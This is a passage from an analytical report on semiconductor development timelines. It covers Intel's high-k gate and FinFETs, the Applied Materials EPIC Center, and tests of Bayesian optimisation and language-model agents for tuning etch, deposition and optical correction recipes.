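To set the threshold correctly, Intel still needed two metals with the right work functions, one for n-type transistors and one for p-type. Work function here means the energy of an electron in the gate relative to one in the channel. No metal had exactly the right work function by itself, so the team had to learn how to adjust the metals. It again tested capacitors first, then transistors.

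#### Thermal stability

In the usual flow, the factory builds the gate first, implants atoms into the silicon on either side of it, and then heats the wafer to repair the damage. Hafnium oxide resists heat, according to Physics Today, but it was very hard to find a metal that had the right work function and could also withstand the heat, especially for p-type transistors.

Intel got around this with a "gate-last" flow, which deposits the gate metal after the hot step. Many competitors considered this too big a change. Some tried the simpler approach of building an ordinary silicon gate and later converting it into a compound of silicon and nickel. By late 2006 nearly everyone had abandoned that approach because nobody could get the work function close enough to the required value.

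All three problems needed new experiments. Simulation suggested the answer to the mobility problem, and faster computers might have produced it sooner. But for the deposition problem, a calculation on a perfect hafnium oxide crystal would not have predicted pockets in a badly grown film. To solve the thermal stability problem, Intel had to choose between process flows, which it could test only by building transistors with them.

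#### From transistors to production

Intel made its first transistors with both the new insulator and metal gates in mid-2003, at its development factory in Oregon. The team used the company's 130-nanometre process, which was about three years old and already in volume production, so any fault was likely to come from the new materials and not from an immature process. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had identified the right insulator and compatible metals.

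Intel began moving the design from research to development in the second half of that year, before it had combined n-type and p-type versions on one wafer. In late 2004 it committed its 45-nanometre node to the design. Bohr and colleagues called this "a gutsy call", because it tied Intel's whole next generation of microprocessors to the design. The first fully working SRAM chips, with more than a billion transistors each, followed in January 2006, and volume production began in the second half of 2007.

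### Years spent waiting

The capacitors failed for two years partly because the team did not yet have a machine that could make smoother films. Atomic layer deposition, which can make them, was so new that Intel's 45-nanometre chips were the first logic chips produced with it, according to Bohr and colleagues. They do not say when the team first had access to a suitable machine, so the length of the wait is unknown. Better analysis might have led the team to suspect the deposition method sooner, but the team would still have needed the machine.

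A replacement for silicon dioxide also had to wait until it was needed. In the late 1990s the silicon dioxide layer could still be made thinner, and it kept getting thinner until the 90-nanometre node. Intel's 65-nanometre chips still used silicon dioxide, at the same thickness. In a 2011 presentation, Intel dated its 90-nanometre node to 2003, 65 nanometres to 2005 and 45 nanometres to 2007, and listed strained silicon as the main transistor innovation of the first two. Strained silicon has a stretched or squeezed crystal that charge moves through more easily, which improved transistors without a thinner insulator.

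This rhythm also affected when the new gate reached production. A new transistor normally enters production with a new node, because customers will not redesign their chips for it otherwise. When Intel committed to the high-k gate in late 2004, the 65-nanometre node was about a year from production and too far along to include it. The next opportunity was in 2007, and Intel would probably still have introduced the gate then even if the research had finished six months earlier.

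When nodes are three years apart, as they now are at TSMC, an innovation that is ready six months sooner catches an earlier node only if it would otherwise have missed that node's deadline by less than six months. If readiness dates fall at random, the chance of that is six months out of 36, or one in six. The innovation then reaches production three years sooner. Otherwise, its production date doesn't change. The average saving is still six months. Companies can make the schedule less rigid by delaying a node for an important feature or adding the feature to a later variant.

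FinFETs took far longer to reach production. A FinFET replaces the flat channel with a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers the fin's top and sides, so it controls the current better. The engineering society IEEE traces the idea to Hitachi's Central Research Laboratory, which demonstrated a device called DELTA in 1989. The industry had little use for it then, because flat transistors began to control current badly only when features shrank below about 25 nanometres. A timeline from KLA shows that transistors did not get below 100 nanometres until 2003.

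The University of California, Berkeley, started its own work on the FinFET in 1997 (Rhodes, 2011, *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*), and Intel adopted a version at its 22-nanometre node. By then flat transistors were becoming an obstacle, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011) reported that Intel expected the move from 32 to 22 nanometres with fins to halve power consumption.

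Production also required much finer patterning than the industry had in 1989. The fins in Intel's first FinFET products were 8 nanometres wide and 34 nanometres high, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. No factory could have made such fins in volume in 1990, even with a finished FinFET recipe.

### How the starting date changes the lead time

| Innovation | Starting point | Date | Years to volume products |
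|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | Intel begins its search for an insulator | Mid-1990s | About 12 |
| | First Intel transistors with both new materials | Mid-2003 | A little over 4 |
| | Intel commits its next node | Late 2004 | About 3 |
| | First working SRAM on the new node | January 2006 | Just under 2 |
| FinFET | First device, at Hitachi | 1989 | 23 |
| | Start of the Berkeley work | 1997 | 15 |
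| | Intel demonstrates a 22-nanometre processor | May 2011 | About 1 |

The high-k rows end at Intel's start of volume production in the second half of 2007. The FinFET rows end in 2012, the year the Japanese museum gives for Intel's first commercial FinFETs. Depending on the starting point, the high-k gate took two to 12 years to reach production, and the FinFET took one to 23.

Some of the dates in the sources also conflict. The text of Bohr and colleagues' article puts the start of the high-k search in the mid-1990s, but its timeline puts it in the late 1990s, which would cut the longest figure to between eight and ten years. In a 2011 announcement reproduced by Design & Reuse, Intel promised that its first FinFET processor would be ready for volume production by the end of that year.

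The end date can also vary by years, depending on which company's production is used. KLA's timeline dates the first volume production of gate-all-around chips, the family that includes nanosheets, to 2022 at Samsung. TSMC's N2 did not reach volume production until late 2025, so a designer tied to TSMC had to wait about three years longer.

Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room at the front for signal wires. Intel's 18A node uses it, so the technology's first production date depends on whether one counts the November 2025 start on development lines in Oregon as production. Because backside power changes the wiring more than the transistor, "first device" is a poor starting point for timing its path to production. Engineers first have to show that they can thin the wafer, align connections through it with the transistors on the other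 side, and carry away the heat.

Complementary field-effect transistors (CFETs) stack an n-type and a p-type transistor to save area. They have not reached production, so any lead time is still growing. Silicon Semiconductor's *Applied Materials and TSMC partner at the EPIC Center* describes joint work on yield, variability and reliability as devices move towards vertical stacking. The companies have not disclosed which devices they are working on, but in Futurum Group's *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner to Drive Semiconductor R&D Roadmap*, an analyst listed CFETs and backside power among the likely topics.

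The most useful starting point for a forecast is the first result that shows the complete structure working at the target dimensions. For Intel's high-k gate, this was the SRAM of January 2006. Counting from an earlier result gives the age of the field, and much of that time may have been spent waiting. Earlier results are still worth tracking, because a company that starts looking only when it needs an answer may be several years too late.

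### Faster simulations at Applied Materials

Applied Materials, which makes deposition and etching machines, simulates materials before it tries to deposit them. The standard method is density functional theory, which uses a simplified form of quantum mechanics to calculate the distribution of electrons in a material. Applied Materials (2026) reported in March that the time for a typical calculation on one candidate had fallen from five days on 64 conventional processor cores to two hours on a single NVIDIA B200 graphics processor. The time to search about 15,000 possible reaction pathways for forming a film had fallen from a week and a half on 400 cores to five hours.

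The rounded times give speed-ups of roughly 60 and 50, and the companies quote 55. The comparison is between one graphics processor and a fixed number of ordinary cores, so renting more cores would probably have narrowed the gap, at least for the pathway searches, many of which can run in parallel. This part of the project doesn't rely on AI. The software does the same physics on a type of chip that is also used to train AI models.

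The partners have sped up other calculations too. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* reports a speedup of up to 10 times for a program that predicts how defects in a material affect a transistor, and up to 35 times for simulations of the shape a process leaves on the wafer. The companies also use NVIDIA's machine-learning software to turn slow simulations of a process chamber into models that respond immediately when an engineer changes a setting. These models are more useful for tuning recipes than for choosing materials.

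Neither company reported making a film, a transistor or a wafer sooner as a result. A calculation does not show whether a supplier can make enough of the starting chemical at the required purity, or whether the chemical will evaporate without breaking down. It does not measure the real film's roughness, the charge the film traps or any contamination it brings into the chamber. It also does not show that any existing machine can coat thousands of wafers consistently. Applied acknowledges part of this in its article, saying that after researchers find the right molecule, the company still has to deposit the material reliably at manufacturing scale.

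Suppose each candidate needs one five-day simulation and then a 29-day short loop, as in the earlier example of a learning cycle. Considering only the time saved, cutting the simulation to two hours reduces the total from 34 days to about 29, a speed-up of about 1.17. In practice, faster simulation may save no time, because engineers can simulate the next candidate while the current one is in the factory.

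Faster simulation could help much more by improving the choice of candidates. If one film in 20 works and the team tests them one at a time, it needs 20 short loops on average, or 580 days. If the team can screen many more candidates and the success rate rises to one in ten, the average falls to 290 days. Success rates from before and after the change would be more informative than the speed-up, but Applied and NVIDIA have published neither. The high-k case is a reason for caution about how far the rate could rise. Intel's early failures came from the deposition method, so better screening of materials would not have prevented them.

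### The EPIC Center

Applied has a much larger project to shorten the path to production. On 12 October 2026 it unveiled the EPIC Center in Sunnyvale, California, a research building with about 1.6 hectares of cleanroom. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are founding partners, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials opens $5 billion EPIC Center in Silicon Valley* (2026). Applied expects its capital spending to reach the widely quoted $5 billion over time as customer projects begin.

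Applied says the centre will shorten the usual path from concept to commercial use, which takes 10 to 12 years, to as little as six (Oreskovic, 2026, *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*). Seven months earlier, the company's article on simulation had put the path from research to volume production at 10 to 15 years. Six years would be 40% to 60% shorter than those figures. Applied has not defined "concept" precisely enough for an outsider to check the claim. If the count starts at the first working transistors, for example, Intel's high-k gate took a little over four years and would have met the six-year target in 2007.

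Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* compares traditional research to a relay, in which materials research, equipment and process development, and integration and pilot production happen in three separate places and each handover takes time. At EPIC, chipmakers' engineers will work in the same building as Applied's, get early access to its machines, and develop materials, processes and equipment in parallel. This explanation for the saving has little to do with AI, which appears often in Applied's publicity but mainly as the source of demand for better chips.

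Parallel work could, in principle, achieve the whole reduction, as a hypothetical programme shows. Suppose that research takes four years, equipment and process development three, and integration three, with a six-month handover between stages. In sequence, the programme takes 11 years. Working in one building might eliminate the handovers and cut the total to ten. If development also starts two years before research ends, and integration starts two years before development ends, the programme takes six years, even though each stage takes as long as before.

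AI would save time by shortening the tasks themselves. If the research stage consisted entirely of short loops like the 29-day example, halving analysis and decision time would make it 1.35 times as fast, cutting it from four years to about three. With the overlaps unchanged, the programme would take five years instead of six. In this example, co-location saves one year, overlapping the stages saves four and AI saves one. Judging how much AI had contributed to a six-year result at EPIC would require separate figures like these for real projects.

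Overlap is risky because equipment engineers who start two years early are building a machine for a material that the researchers may yet reject. If that happens, the engineers have to redo part of the work, and the schedule gets longer again. Gary Dickerson, Applied's chief executive, argues that companies that collaborate learn earlier what is technically feasible and should run into fewer dead ends. The argument is reasonable, but EPIC has only just opened and has no completed projects to support it.

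Intel already did its research and process development within one company, and built its first high-k metal gate transistors in its own development factory. The effort still took about 12 years, so putting researchers and process engineers together does not guarantee a six-year path. But early access to a good atomic layer deposition machine might have saved much of the two years the team lost to poor films. C.C. Wei of TSMC also cited early access to equipment as a benefit of the partnership.

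Each partner will still have to transfer its results from EPIC to its own factory, because the centre will not make commercial chips. Competing companies will have private test areas there, so a solution that one chipmaker finds with Applied may not reach the others. A six-year project that began when the centre opened would reach production in late 2032.

### CARISSMA and AI-run experiments

Simulation does not speed up the physical experiments themselves. In autonomous experimentation, robots make and measure samples, and AI software uses the results to choose what to try next. This could shorten most parts of a short loop, including the analysis and the decision, and so speed up pathfinding more directly than faster computation does.

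The US government planned a programme to test the approach on chip materials. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for it, called CARISSMA, with about $100 million for university-led teams. The goal was to show within five years that teams could design new sustainable materials and processes and have industry adopt them for testing, so even complete success would have stopped well short of production.

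NIST's call for proposals, *CHIPS AI/AE for Rapid, Industry-informed Sustainable Semiconductor Materials and Processes (CARISSMA) Competition*, described experiments to characterise materials as slow, labour-intensive and "often the rate-limiting step" in validating a material, and said that a shortage of them limits the models used to design materials. Both are good reasons to automate measurement as well as computation. As an example of automation, the call cited a group of linked laboratories, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, that had picked out 21 promising materials from more than 150,000 candidates, though such materials are still at the start of the sequence of tests.

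CARISSMA never made an award. The Department of Commerce closed the competition on 24 September 2025, according to NIST's *CHIPS R&D Funding Opportunities*, and invited applicants to try a new general call for proposals instead. The closure came during a wider reorganisation. A month earlier, the department had removed Natcast, the non-profit that ran the national semiconductor research centre, and decided to administer the research money itself, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025). CARISSMA provides no evidence for or against AI-run experiments because the experiments never took place.

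The department later paid for AI materials discovery on a larger scale. In June 2026 it signed a $500 million agreement with SandboxAQ, a company that combines physical simulation with AI, and took a minority stake in it. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*, the company will search for replacements for PFAS, the persistent fluorine compounds known as "forever chemicals", and for new catalysts, magnets and backup batteries. Most of this work concerns a factory's supplies and equipment, and none of it covers the transistor's materials, so success would make supply more secure but would not necessarily bring a new node to production sooner.

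The CARISSMA document cites estimates from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, of how long the industry would need to replace PFAS. Adoption would take three to four years if a suitable substitute already exists, three to 15 years if a possible substitute requires changes to machines or processes, and up to 25 years if chemists have to invent a new substance. The group's members have an interest in long estimates because they would bear the cost of a quick ban. If the estimates are right, AI could save many years by finding a good substitute where none is known, but the industry would still need at least three years to adopt it.

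## Developing the individual process steps

Once a company has chosen its transistor and materials, its engineers need a recipe for each step of the flow. A recipe is the set of machine settings, such as pressure, gas flow and temperature, that gives the required result on the wafer. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly half of the steps are complex plasma processes such as etching and deposition. For each of these, engineers typically test about a hundred recipes out of many trillions of possibilities, at more than $1,000 per test. Kanarik and colleagues work at Lam Research, which makes the machines for these steps.

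Most of these tests are short loops. AI could shorten each one, and by choosing better experiments it could also reduce their number.

### From specification to recipe

A typical task is to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. In the version that Kanarik and colleagues simulated, the mask opening is 200 nanometres wide and the recipe has 11 settings. The specification covers six outcomes, including the hole's width at the top and at its widest point, the difference in width between top and bottom, and the amount of mask left. The recipe must bring all six within their tolerances at once.

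Developing a process step is hard because a change that improves one outcome can worsen another. For example, the gases that etch a hole in oxide also deposit a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. Too little coating lets the plasma wear through the mask, while too much stops the etch before it reaches the bottom.

Engineers first screen the settings to find out which ones matter. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for 11 settings would take 2,048 runs, so a designed experiment uses a small, balanced subset. A standard 12-run design holds each setting high in six runs and low in the other six, with a different pattern for each setting. The effect of a setting is the average result of its six high runs minus the average of its six low runs. If the team instead used the 12 runs for one baseline and 11 single changes, each effect would come from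 only two runs, and its random error would be about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six).

In such a small design, the joint effect of two settings can look like the effect of a third, so engineers follow it with a fuller experiment on the few settings that matter most. A model that includes curvature and interactions between pairs of settings has 10 coefficients for three settings but 78 for all 11. Fitting it takes at least one run per coefficient, so testing all 11 settings this way would use most of a hundred-run budget.

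### Fast measurements and cross-sections

The time per experiment depends heavily on how the team measures the result.

| Measurement | When the result is available | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Light from the plasma | During the run | Changes in the plasma's chemistry |
| Reflected light or a quartz sensor | During deposition | Film growth on a flat surface |
| Optical inspection from above | Soon after the run | Widths and visible defects |
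| Electron microscope image of a cross-section | After someone cuts and prepares the sample | Depth, wall angle and bulges inside a hole or trench |

Several groups are trying to get more from the fast measurements. *In-situ and Non-contact Etch Depth Prediction in Plasma Etching via Machine Learning* (2025) predicts etch depth from camera colours, using data from 84 etching conditions on small pieces of oxide-coated wafer. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses plasma light and machine readings to predict the depth at 89 points across a wafer. Neither depth nor colour shows whether a deep hole has straight walls, so an engineer still has to cut the hole open to check.

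Calibrated simulators could reduce the number of cross-sections needed. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, adjusted the hidden parameters of an etching simulator until it matched a few real cross-sections of silicon trenches, and then used it to predict the depth and wall angle of trenches left out of the calibration. Within each of the two recipes they tested, only the number of etch cycles and the opening width varied, so the results don't show that the simulator can predict the effect of a new gas flow or power, which an engineer looking for a recipe would need. For plasma-assisted atomic layer deposition in deep features, *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) reports that cross-sections from two experiments were enough to predict the required exposure time to within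 5% in the simplest case it considered.

### The process window and the second chamber

A recipe that meets the specification once may fail a week later, because deposits build up in the chamber and its parts wear. Engineers therefore look for a recipe with a wide process window, the range of settings over which every outcome stays within tolerance. Suppose a hole's width may vary by 4 nanometres either way, and changes by 2 nanometres for each 1% change in pressure. The pressure can drift by 2% before the step fails. A recipe with half that sensitivity tolerates a drift of 4%, and may be the better choice even if its average result is slightly further from the target. To find the edges of the window, the team has to run wafers that it expects to fail.

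The team then repeats the recipe on a second chamber, which also shortens queues once the factory can use both. Nominally identical chambers rarely give identical results, and even a single chamber's results change over time. In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik said that a recipe from three years ago would probably not give exactly the same result today, because of variables that nobody records. A large set of old data is therefore less useful than one might expect, and the team has to run some new wafers on each new chamber.

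### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

A designed experiment fixes a whole set of runs in advance, although engineers use each set to plan the next. Bayesian optimisation updates its plan after every run or small batch:

1. Engineers run a few recipes and score each by its distance from the target.
2. Software fits a statistical model to the scores, on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results.
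3. For each untested recipe, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is larger for recipes unlike those already tested.
4. A formula combines the two numbers to select the next recipe. Engineers run it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

One common formula selects the recipe with the lowest value of

predicted error − *κ* × uncertainty

where *κ* sets how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose recipe A has a predicted error of 4 nanometres with an uncertainty of 0.5, and recipe B has a predicted error of 5 with an uncertainty of 3. With *κ* = 1, A scores 3.5 and B scores 2, so the software selects B, which might turn out to be much better than A. With *κ* = 0.2, A scores 3.9 and B scores 4.4, so it selects A.

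### Lam's contest between engineers and algorithms

To test whether such software could beat engineers, Kanarik and colleagues made a game of etching the deep hole on a simulator. A player submitted a batch of recipes and got back the six outcomes and an image of each hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Players tried to reach the target at the lowest cost. Of 35,000 random recipes the team tried beforehand, only 0.003%, or about one, met the target.

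The human players included six process engineers with doctorates, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They submitted four recipes per batch on average and almost always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then more slowly as they tried to bring all six outcomes within tolerance at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

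The three algorithms, all kinds of Bayesian optimisation, each started with 32 random recipes and then chose one recipe per batch. The team ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped a run once it had cost as much as the best engineer had spent. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat that engineer. The team let one run continue past that limit, and it reached the target at $739,000.

Kanarik and colleagues attributed the failure to the algorithms' lack of prior knowledge. The engineers knew roughly what changing the pressure or adding a gas would do, so they could rule out most recipes without testing them. The algorithms started with no knowledge of chemistry, and 32 random recipes provide little information when one possible recipe in 33,000 works. The cost rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage, because a recipe submitted alone cost $2,000, while recipes in a batch of four cost $1,250 each.

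The team then tried a "human first–computer last" strategy. It gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to a chosen handover point instead of random recipes, and the engineer narrowed the range of each setting. Within those ranges, 0.27% of random recipes met the target, about 90 times as many as before. With the earliest of five handover points, reaching the target still usually cost more than it did with the engineer alone. With the third, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's costs. Later handovers raised the cost again, because the engineer's fine-tuning was expensive and gave the algorithm little further help.

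The team had to try all five handover points to find the best one, which varied with the engineer and the algorithm. In the Silicon Semiconductor interview, Kanarik said that a fairly wide range of handover points still saved money.

### Why half the cost may not mean half the time

Kanarik said in the same interview that halving the cost "might" halve the time, since the team would run fewer experiments. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a later talk on the study, makes a stronger claim, calling the combined approach "dramatically faster". The study did not measure calendar time, and its cost rules show how cost and time can diverge.

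At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 21 batches. If the engineer hands over after four batches, having spent $20,000, the remaining $32,000 of the $52,000 total pays for 16 batches of one recipe each. The combined approach then needs 32 recipes instead of 84, but 20 batches instead of 21. If every batch takes the same time, the cost halves and the schedule shortens by less than 5%. Software that proposed four recipes at once would probably save more time, though it would choose each recipe based on fewer results.

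The simulator also left out queues for the machine, differences between wafers and drift in the chamber. Kanarik had first wanted to hold the contest on real wafers, but a colleague suggested a simulation to avoid that noise. The simulation made the comparison fairer, but less like factory work. The costs also excluded the engineers' pay. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab*, Kanarik said that Lam had begun to use the approach on real wafers, but gave no figures for time or cost.

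In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tried to give the software a better start. They trained one neural network to imitate the etching machine, then a second to work backwards from a target to a recipe. They reported reaching the target in five iterations, clearly outperforming Bayesian optimisation and human experts. But that count excludes the experiments needed to train the first network. The method also requires knowing how each outcome would respond to a small change in each setting. Engineers can't read this directly from a real etcher, so they would have to estimate it with more wafers.

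### Reasoning models and atomic layer deposition

Language models have some knowledge of chemistry, which might overcome the poor start. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition. Each of the two gases in this process stops reacting once it has covered the surface, so dosing beyond that point adds no growth. The task was to find the shortest pair of dose times that still gave almost full growth per cycle.

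The test used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on five simulated processes. Each model made ten attempts at each process from each of two starting guesses, either 0.2 or 2 seconds for both doses, for 200 attempts in all. The prompt explained the principle but gave no search strategy or information about the particular process.

The models reported success in 199 of the 200 attempts. In the median result, growth was 2% below the maximum. Most attempts took between 5 and 15 experiments, about as many as researchers report when they develop such processes by hand. In an earlier study, a Gaussian-process optimiser needed almost ten times as many, although it also had to find how long to flush the reactor between gases.

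The starting guess strongly influenced the answer. On a slow process with a guess of 0.2 seconds, GPT-5 stopped too early, at 86% of full growth on average. On a fast process with a guess of 2 seconds, which was already long enough, it chose doses that totalled 3.6 seconds. From the shorter guess, it chose doses that totalled 2.0 seconds, for only 2% less growth. Results also varied between attempts. In one set of ten attempts, the model gave three final recipes that it had never tried on the reactor.

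The models did worst when Yanguas-Gil added a side reaction that kept the film growing for as long as the dose lasted, so that no dose time was correct. o3 noticed the continued growth in three, five or six out of ten attempts, depending on the strength of the reaction. In most of the attempts that missed it, o3 had not tried long doses. The models' written reasoning was sound, but they had not collected the data that would have shown the problem. An engineer could prevent this by requiring one very long dose in every search.

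For fully automatic tuning of well-behaved processes, Yanguas-Gil found no significant advantage over simpler algorithms. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But Yanguas-Gil's later review, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), still took its examples of this kind of repeated optimisation from simulated reactors. It also reported a simpler test, in which models had to identify the gases a real reactor should use for a requested film. On that test, o3 scored 0.96 out of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78, below its predecessor's 0.85.

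### VPEvolve and optical correction recipes

Engineers can develop some recipes without a wafer for each trial, such as those for optical proximity correction. A scanner prints a distorted version of the mask, so engineers alter the mask's shapes to compensate. The correction software's recipe may contain a few dozen lines of general settings and thousands of lines of local rules for particular patterns. A new rule that fixes one pattern can spoil another.

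*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) used a language-model agent for this work, a program that lets a model use tools and respond to the results. The agent had process manuals, layout-analysis tools and Siemens's commercial correction software. After each simulation it recorded what had changed and why, and it consulted these notes before the next attempt. The test used 20 small areas of a 45-nanometre academic design, half from the layer that forms the transistor gates and half from the first wiring layer. Each method had ten simulations per area to reduce the largest edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should print and where it does.

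| Method | Gate layer: average largest error | Wiring layer: average largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Best competing agent | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without its notes or earlier trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| Full VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimisation could adjust only the general settings, whereas the agents could also add local rules. This difference explains at most part of VPEvolve's advantage, because the competing agents could add rules too and did little better than Bayesian optimisation on the gate layer. The notes cannot explain most of the advantage either, because VPEvolve achieved 79% of its improvement on the gate layer and 93% on the wiring layer without them. The engineering guidance and layout tools probably account for much of it, but the study did not test them separately.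 The choice of model seems to have mattered less. The main results came from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and none of six others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, did better on either layer.

Li and colleagues ran each method only once per area and printed no wafers. The remaining error of 15.7 nanometres on the wiring layer is large for a 45-nanometre process, though the agent reduced it to 10.9 nanometres with 100 simulations on one wiring area. Still, the agent gets each result without waiting for a factory, so better choices save time directly until the team orders a mask. The team then has to wait for the mask and a printed wafer to find out whether the simulation was right.

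### Tests on real machines

The most informative test for a planner is on laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into chips. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) tuned 11 settings on real production wafers. Strength tests require breaking at least ten chips on each side, so the software ran 117 iterations with optical inspection alone, then added strength tests for the last 57.

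The search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so automation saved expert labour but no calendar time. The software's final recipe cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for an engineer's recipe. When an engineer then refined the software's recipe, the speed rose to 4.03 wafers an hour. Here the computer went first and the human last, the reverse of Lam's order, which suggests that the best division of labour depends on the step. The study checked each final recipe on only one wafer, and some of its authors work for ASMPT, whose dicing machine it used.

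A person using a simple method can also do nearly as well as the software when there are few settings. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, a researcher adjusted four deposition settings one after another and nearly matched an earlier Bayesian search after 58 runs.

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, tested stronger language models on a machine that deposits films by knocking atoms off a solid target. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5 and later Claude Fable 5.1, had to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick to within 3%. The first two mirrors missed that thickness by about 20%, mainly because carbon built up 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After the agent received the measurements,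 its next two mirrors missed by 2.26% and then 0.79%.

The main correction was easy once the agent had the measurement. The carbon layers were 7.0 nanometres thick instead of 5.4 after 133 seconds, so scaling the time in proportion gives between 102 and 103 seconds. The agent chose 103.6 seconds, then 103.0. The rest of the work was harder. The team had to send samples out for the X-ray measurement. In one attempt the plasma never started, and the agent didn't notice because the power reading was outdated. Another attempt ran to the end with no sample in the holder. The team recorded 16 faults in the software, its settings and its records. It also never ran the human-written recipe it had planned as a comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the agent was faster than a person. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

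### What limits each kind of step

These studies suggest that the main limit differs from step to step, although the evidence for any one of them is thin.

| Work | Main limit | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical correction recipes | Choice of experiments, until the mask order | An agent with good tools and engineering guidance |
| Fine-tuning an etch with many settings | Choice of experiments and cross-sections | Bayesian optimisation from an engineer's starting point |
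| Deposition on a flat surface | Access to the machine | Measurement during the run |
| Deposition or etching in deep features | Cross-sections | Faster sample preparation; calibrated simulators |
| Retuning on a second chamber | Access to the chamber and measurement | Reserved machine time; software that starts from the first recipe |
| A defect or poor film that no available setting removes | Hardware | A new or modified machine |

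Algorithms should be good at retuning, as Kanarik and colleagues expected, because the search starts close to the target. But retuning may need only a few runs, in which case most of the delay is the wait for the chamber.

Searching over recipes can waste time when the problem is in the hardware. Semiconductor Engineering describes a cleaning machine at the toolmaker TEL that left a ring of watermarks on wafers. Engineers found that droplets of the drying liquid were absorbing moisture from the air before evaporating, and they removed the defect by changing the airflow in the chamber. A search limited to the liquids and their timing might never have found that solution. Similarly, the problem with Intel's early high-k films was the deposition method itself.

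For an etch that needs cross-sections, choosing better recipes and measuring faster can save the same amount of time. Suppose a team needs 20 batches, each taking one day on the machine, three days for cross-sections and one day to choose the next recipes, for a total of 100 days. Making the choice instantly would save 20 days. Choosing better recipes, so that only 12 batches were needed, would save 40 days, as would getting cross-sections in one day instead of three. Better choices and faster cross-sections together would cut the total to 36 days, but the 64 days saved would help the programme only if this etch is on the critical path.

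## Combining the steps into a complete process

Engineers usually develop each recipe in short loops, then run all the recipes in one flow during integration. A step that passed on its own can then fail because an earlier step leaves a different surface from the one on the test wafers, or because a later step damages its result.

### Why modules that pass alone fail together

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
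| Heat | A hot step makes atoms that an earlier step placed in the silicon spread too far |
| Mechanical stress | A film pulls on the wafer and bends it, so the next pattern lands out of place |
| Etch damage | The plasma that opens a contact hole drives charge through the gate insulator and weakens it |
| Contamination | Residue from an etch stops the next film from sticking |
| Alignment | A contact and a gate are each slightly out of place, within tolerance but in opposite directions, and touch |
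| Surface shape | Polishing leaves dips where wires are dense, and the next pattern prints out of focus there |

Engineers set a heat budget for the whole flow because the effects of hot steps accumulate. If atoms spread 2 nanometres in one step and 1.5 in another, they spread 2.5 in total (the square root of 2² + 1.5²). A transistor that tolerates 2.2 nanometres of spread could therefore withstand either step alone but not both.

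Two modules may also need the same space. An insulating wall called a spacer separates a transistor's gate from the contact beside it. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) explains that a thicker spacer leaves less room for the contact and sharply raises its resistance, while a thinner one can lower yield and reliability. TSMC changed both modules for its first 3-nanometre process. It made the spacer from a material with a lower dielectric constant and put a hard insulating cap on the gate, so that a misplaced contact lands on the cap. In TSMC's data, contacts could be up to 3 nanometres out of place with little effect on leakage. But a misplaced contact still sits closer to the gate, and the extra capacitance slows the circuit.

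### How one fault moves through a nanosheet flow

The factory builds a nanosheet transistor, the type in TSMC's N2, in roughly this order:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. The silicon layers will become the channels, and the silicon-germanium only holds them apart.
2. It etches the stack into strips, builds a temporary gate across each strip, and cuts away the stack on both sides of the gate to expose the ends of the layers.
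3. It etches the exposed silicon-germanium back by a few nanometres and fills the notches with insulator. These plugs are the inner spacers.
4. It grows the source and drain, the terminals between which current flows, from the exposed ends of the silicon.
5. It removes the temporary gate and etches out the remaining silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended between source and drain. This step is called channel release.
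6. It fills the gaps around the sheets with the gate insulator and metal.
7. It adds the contacts, then the wiring.

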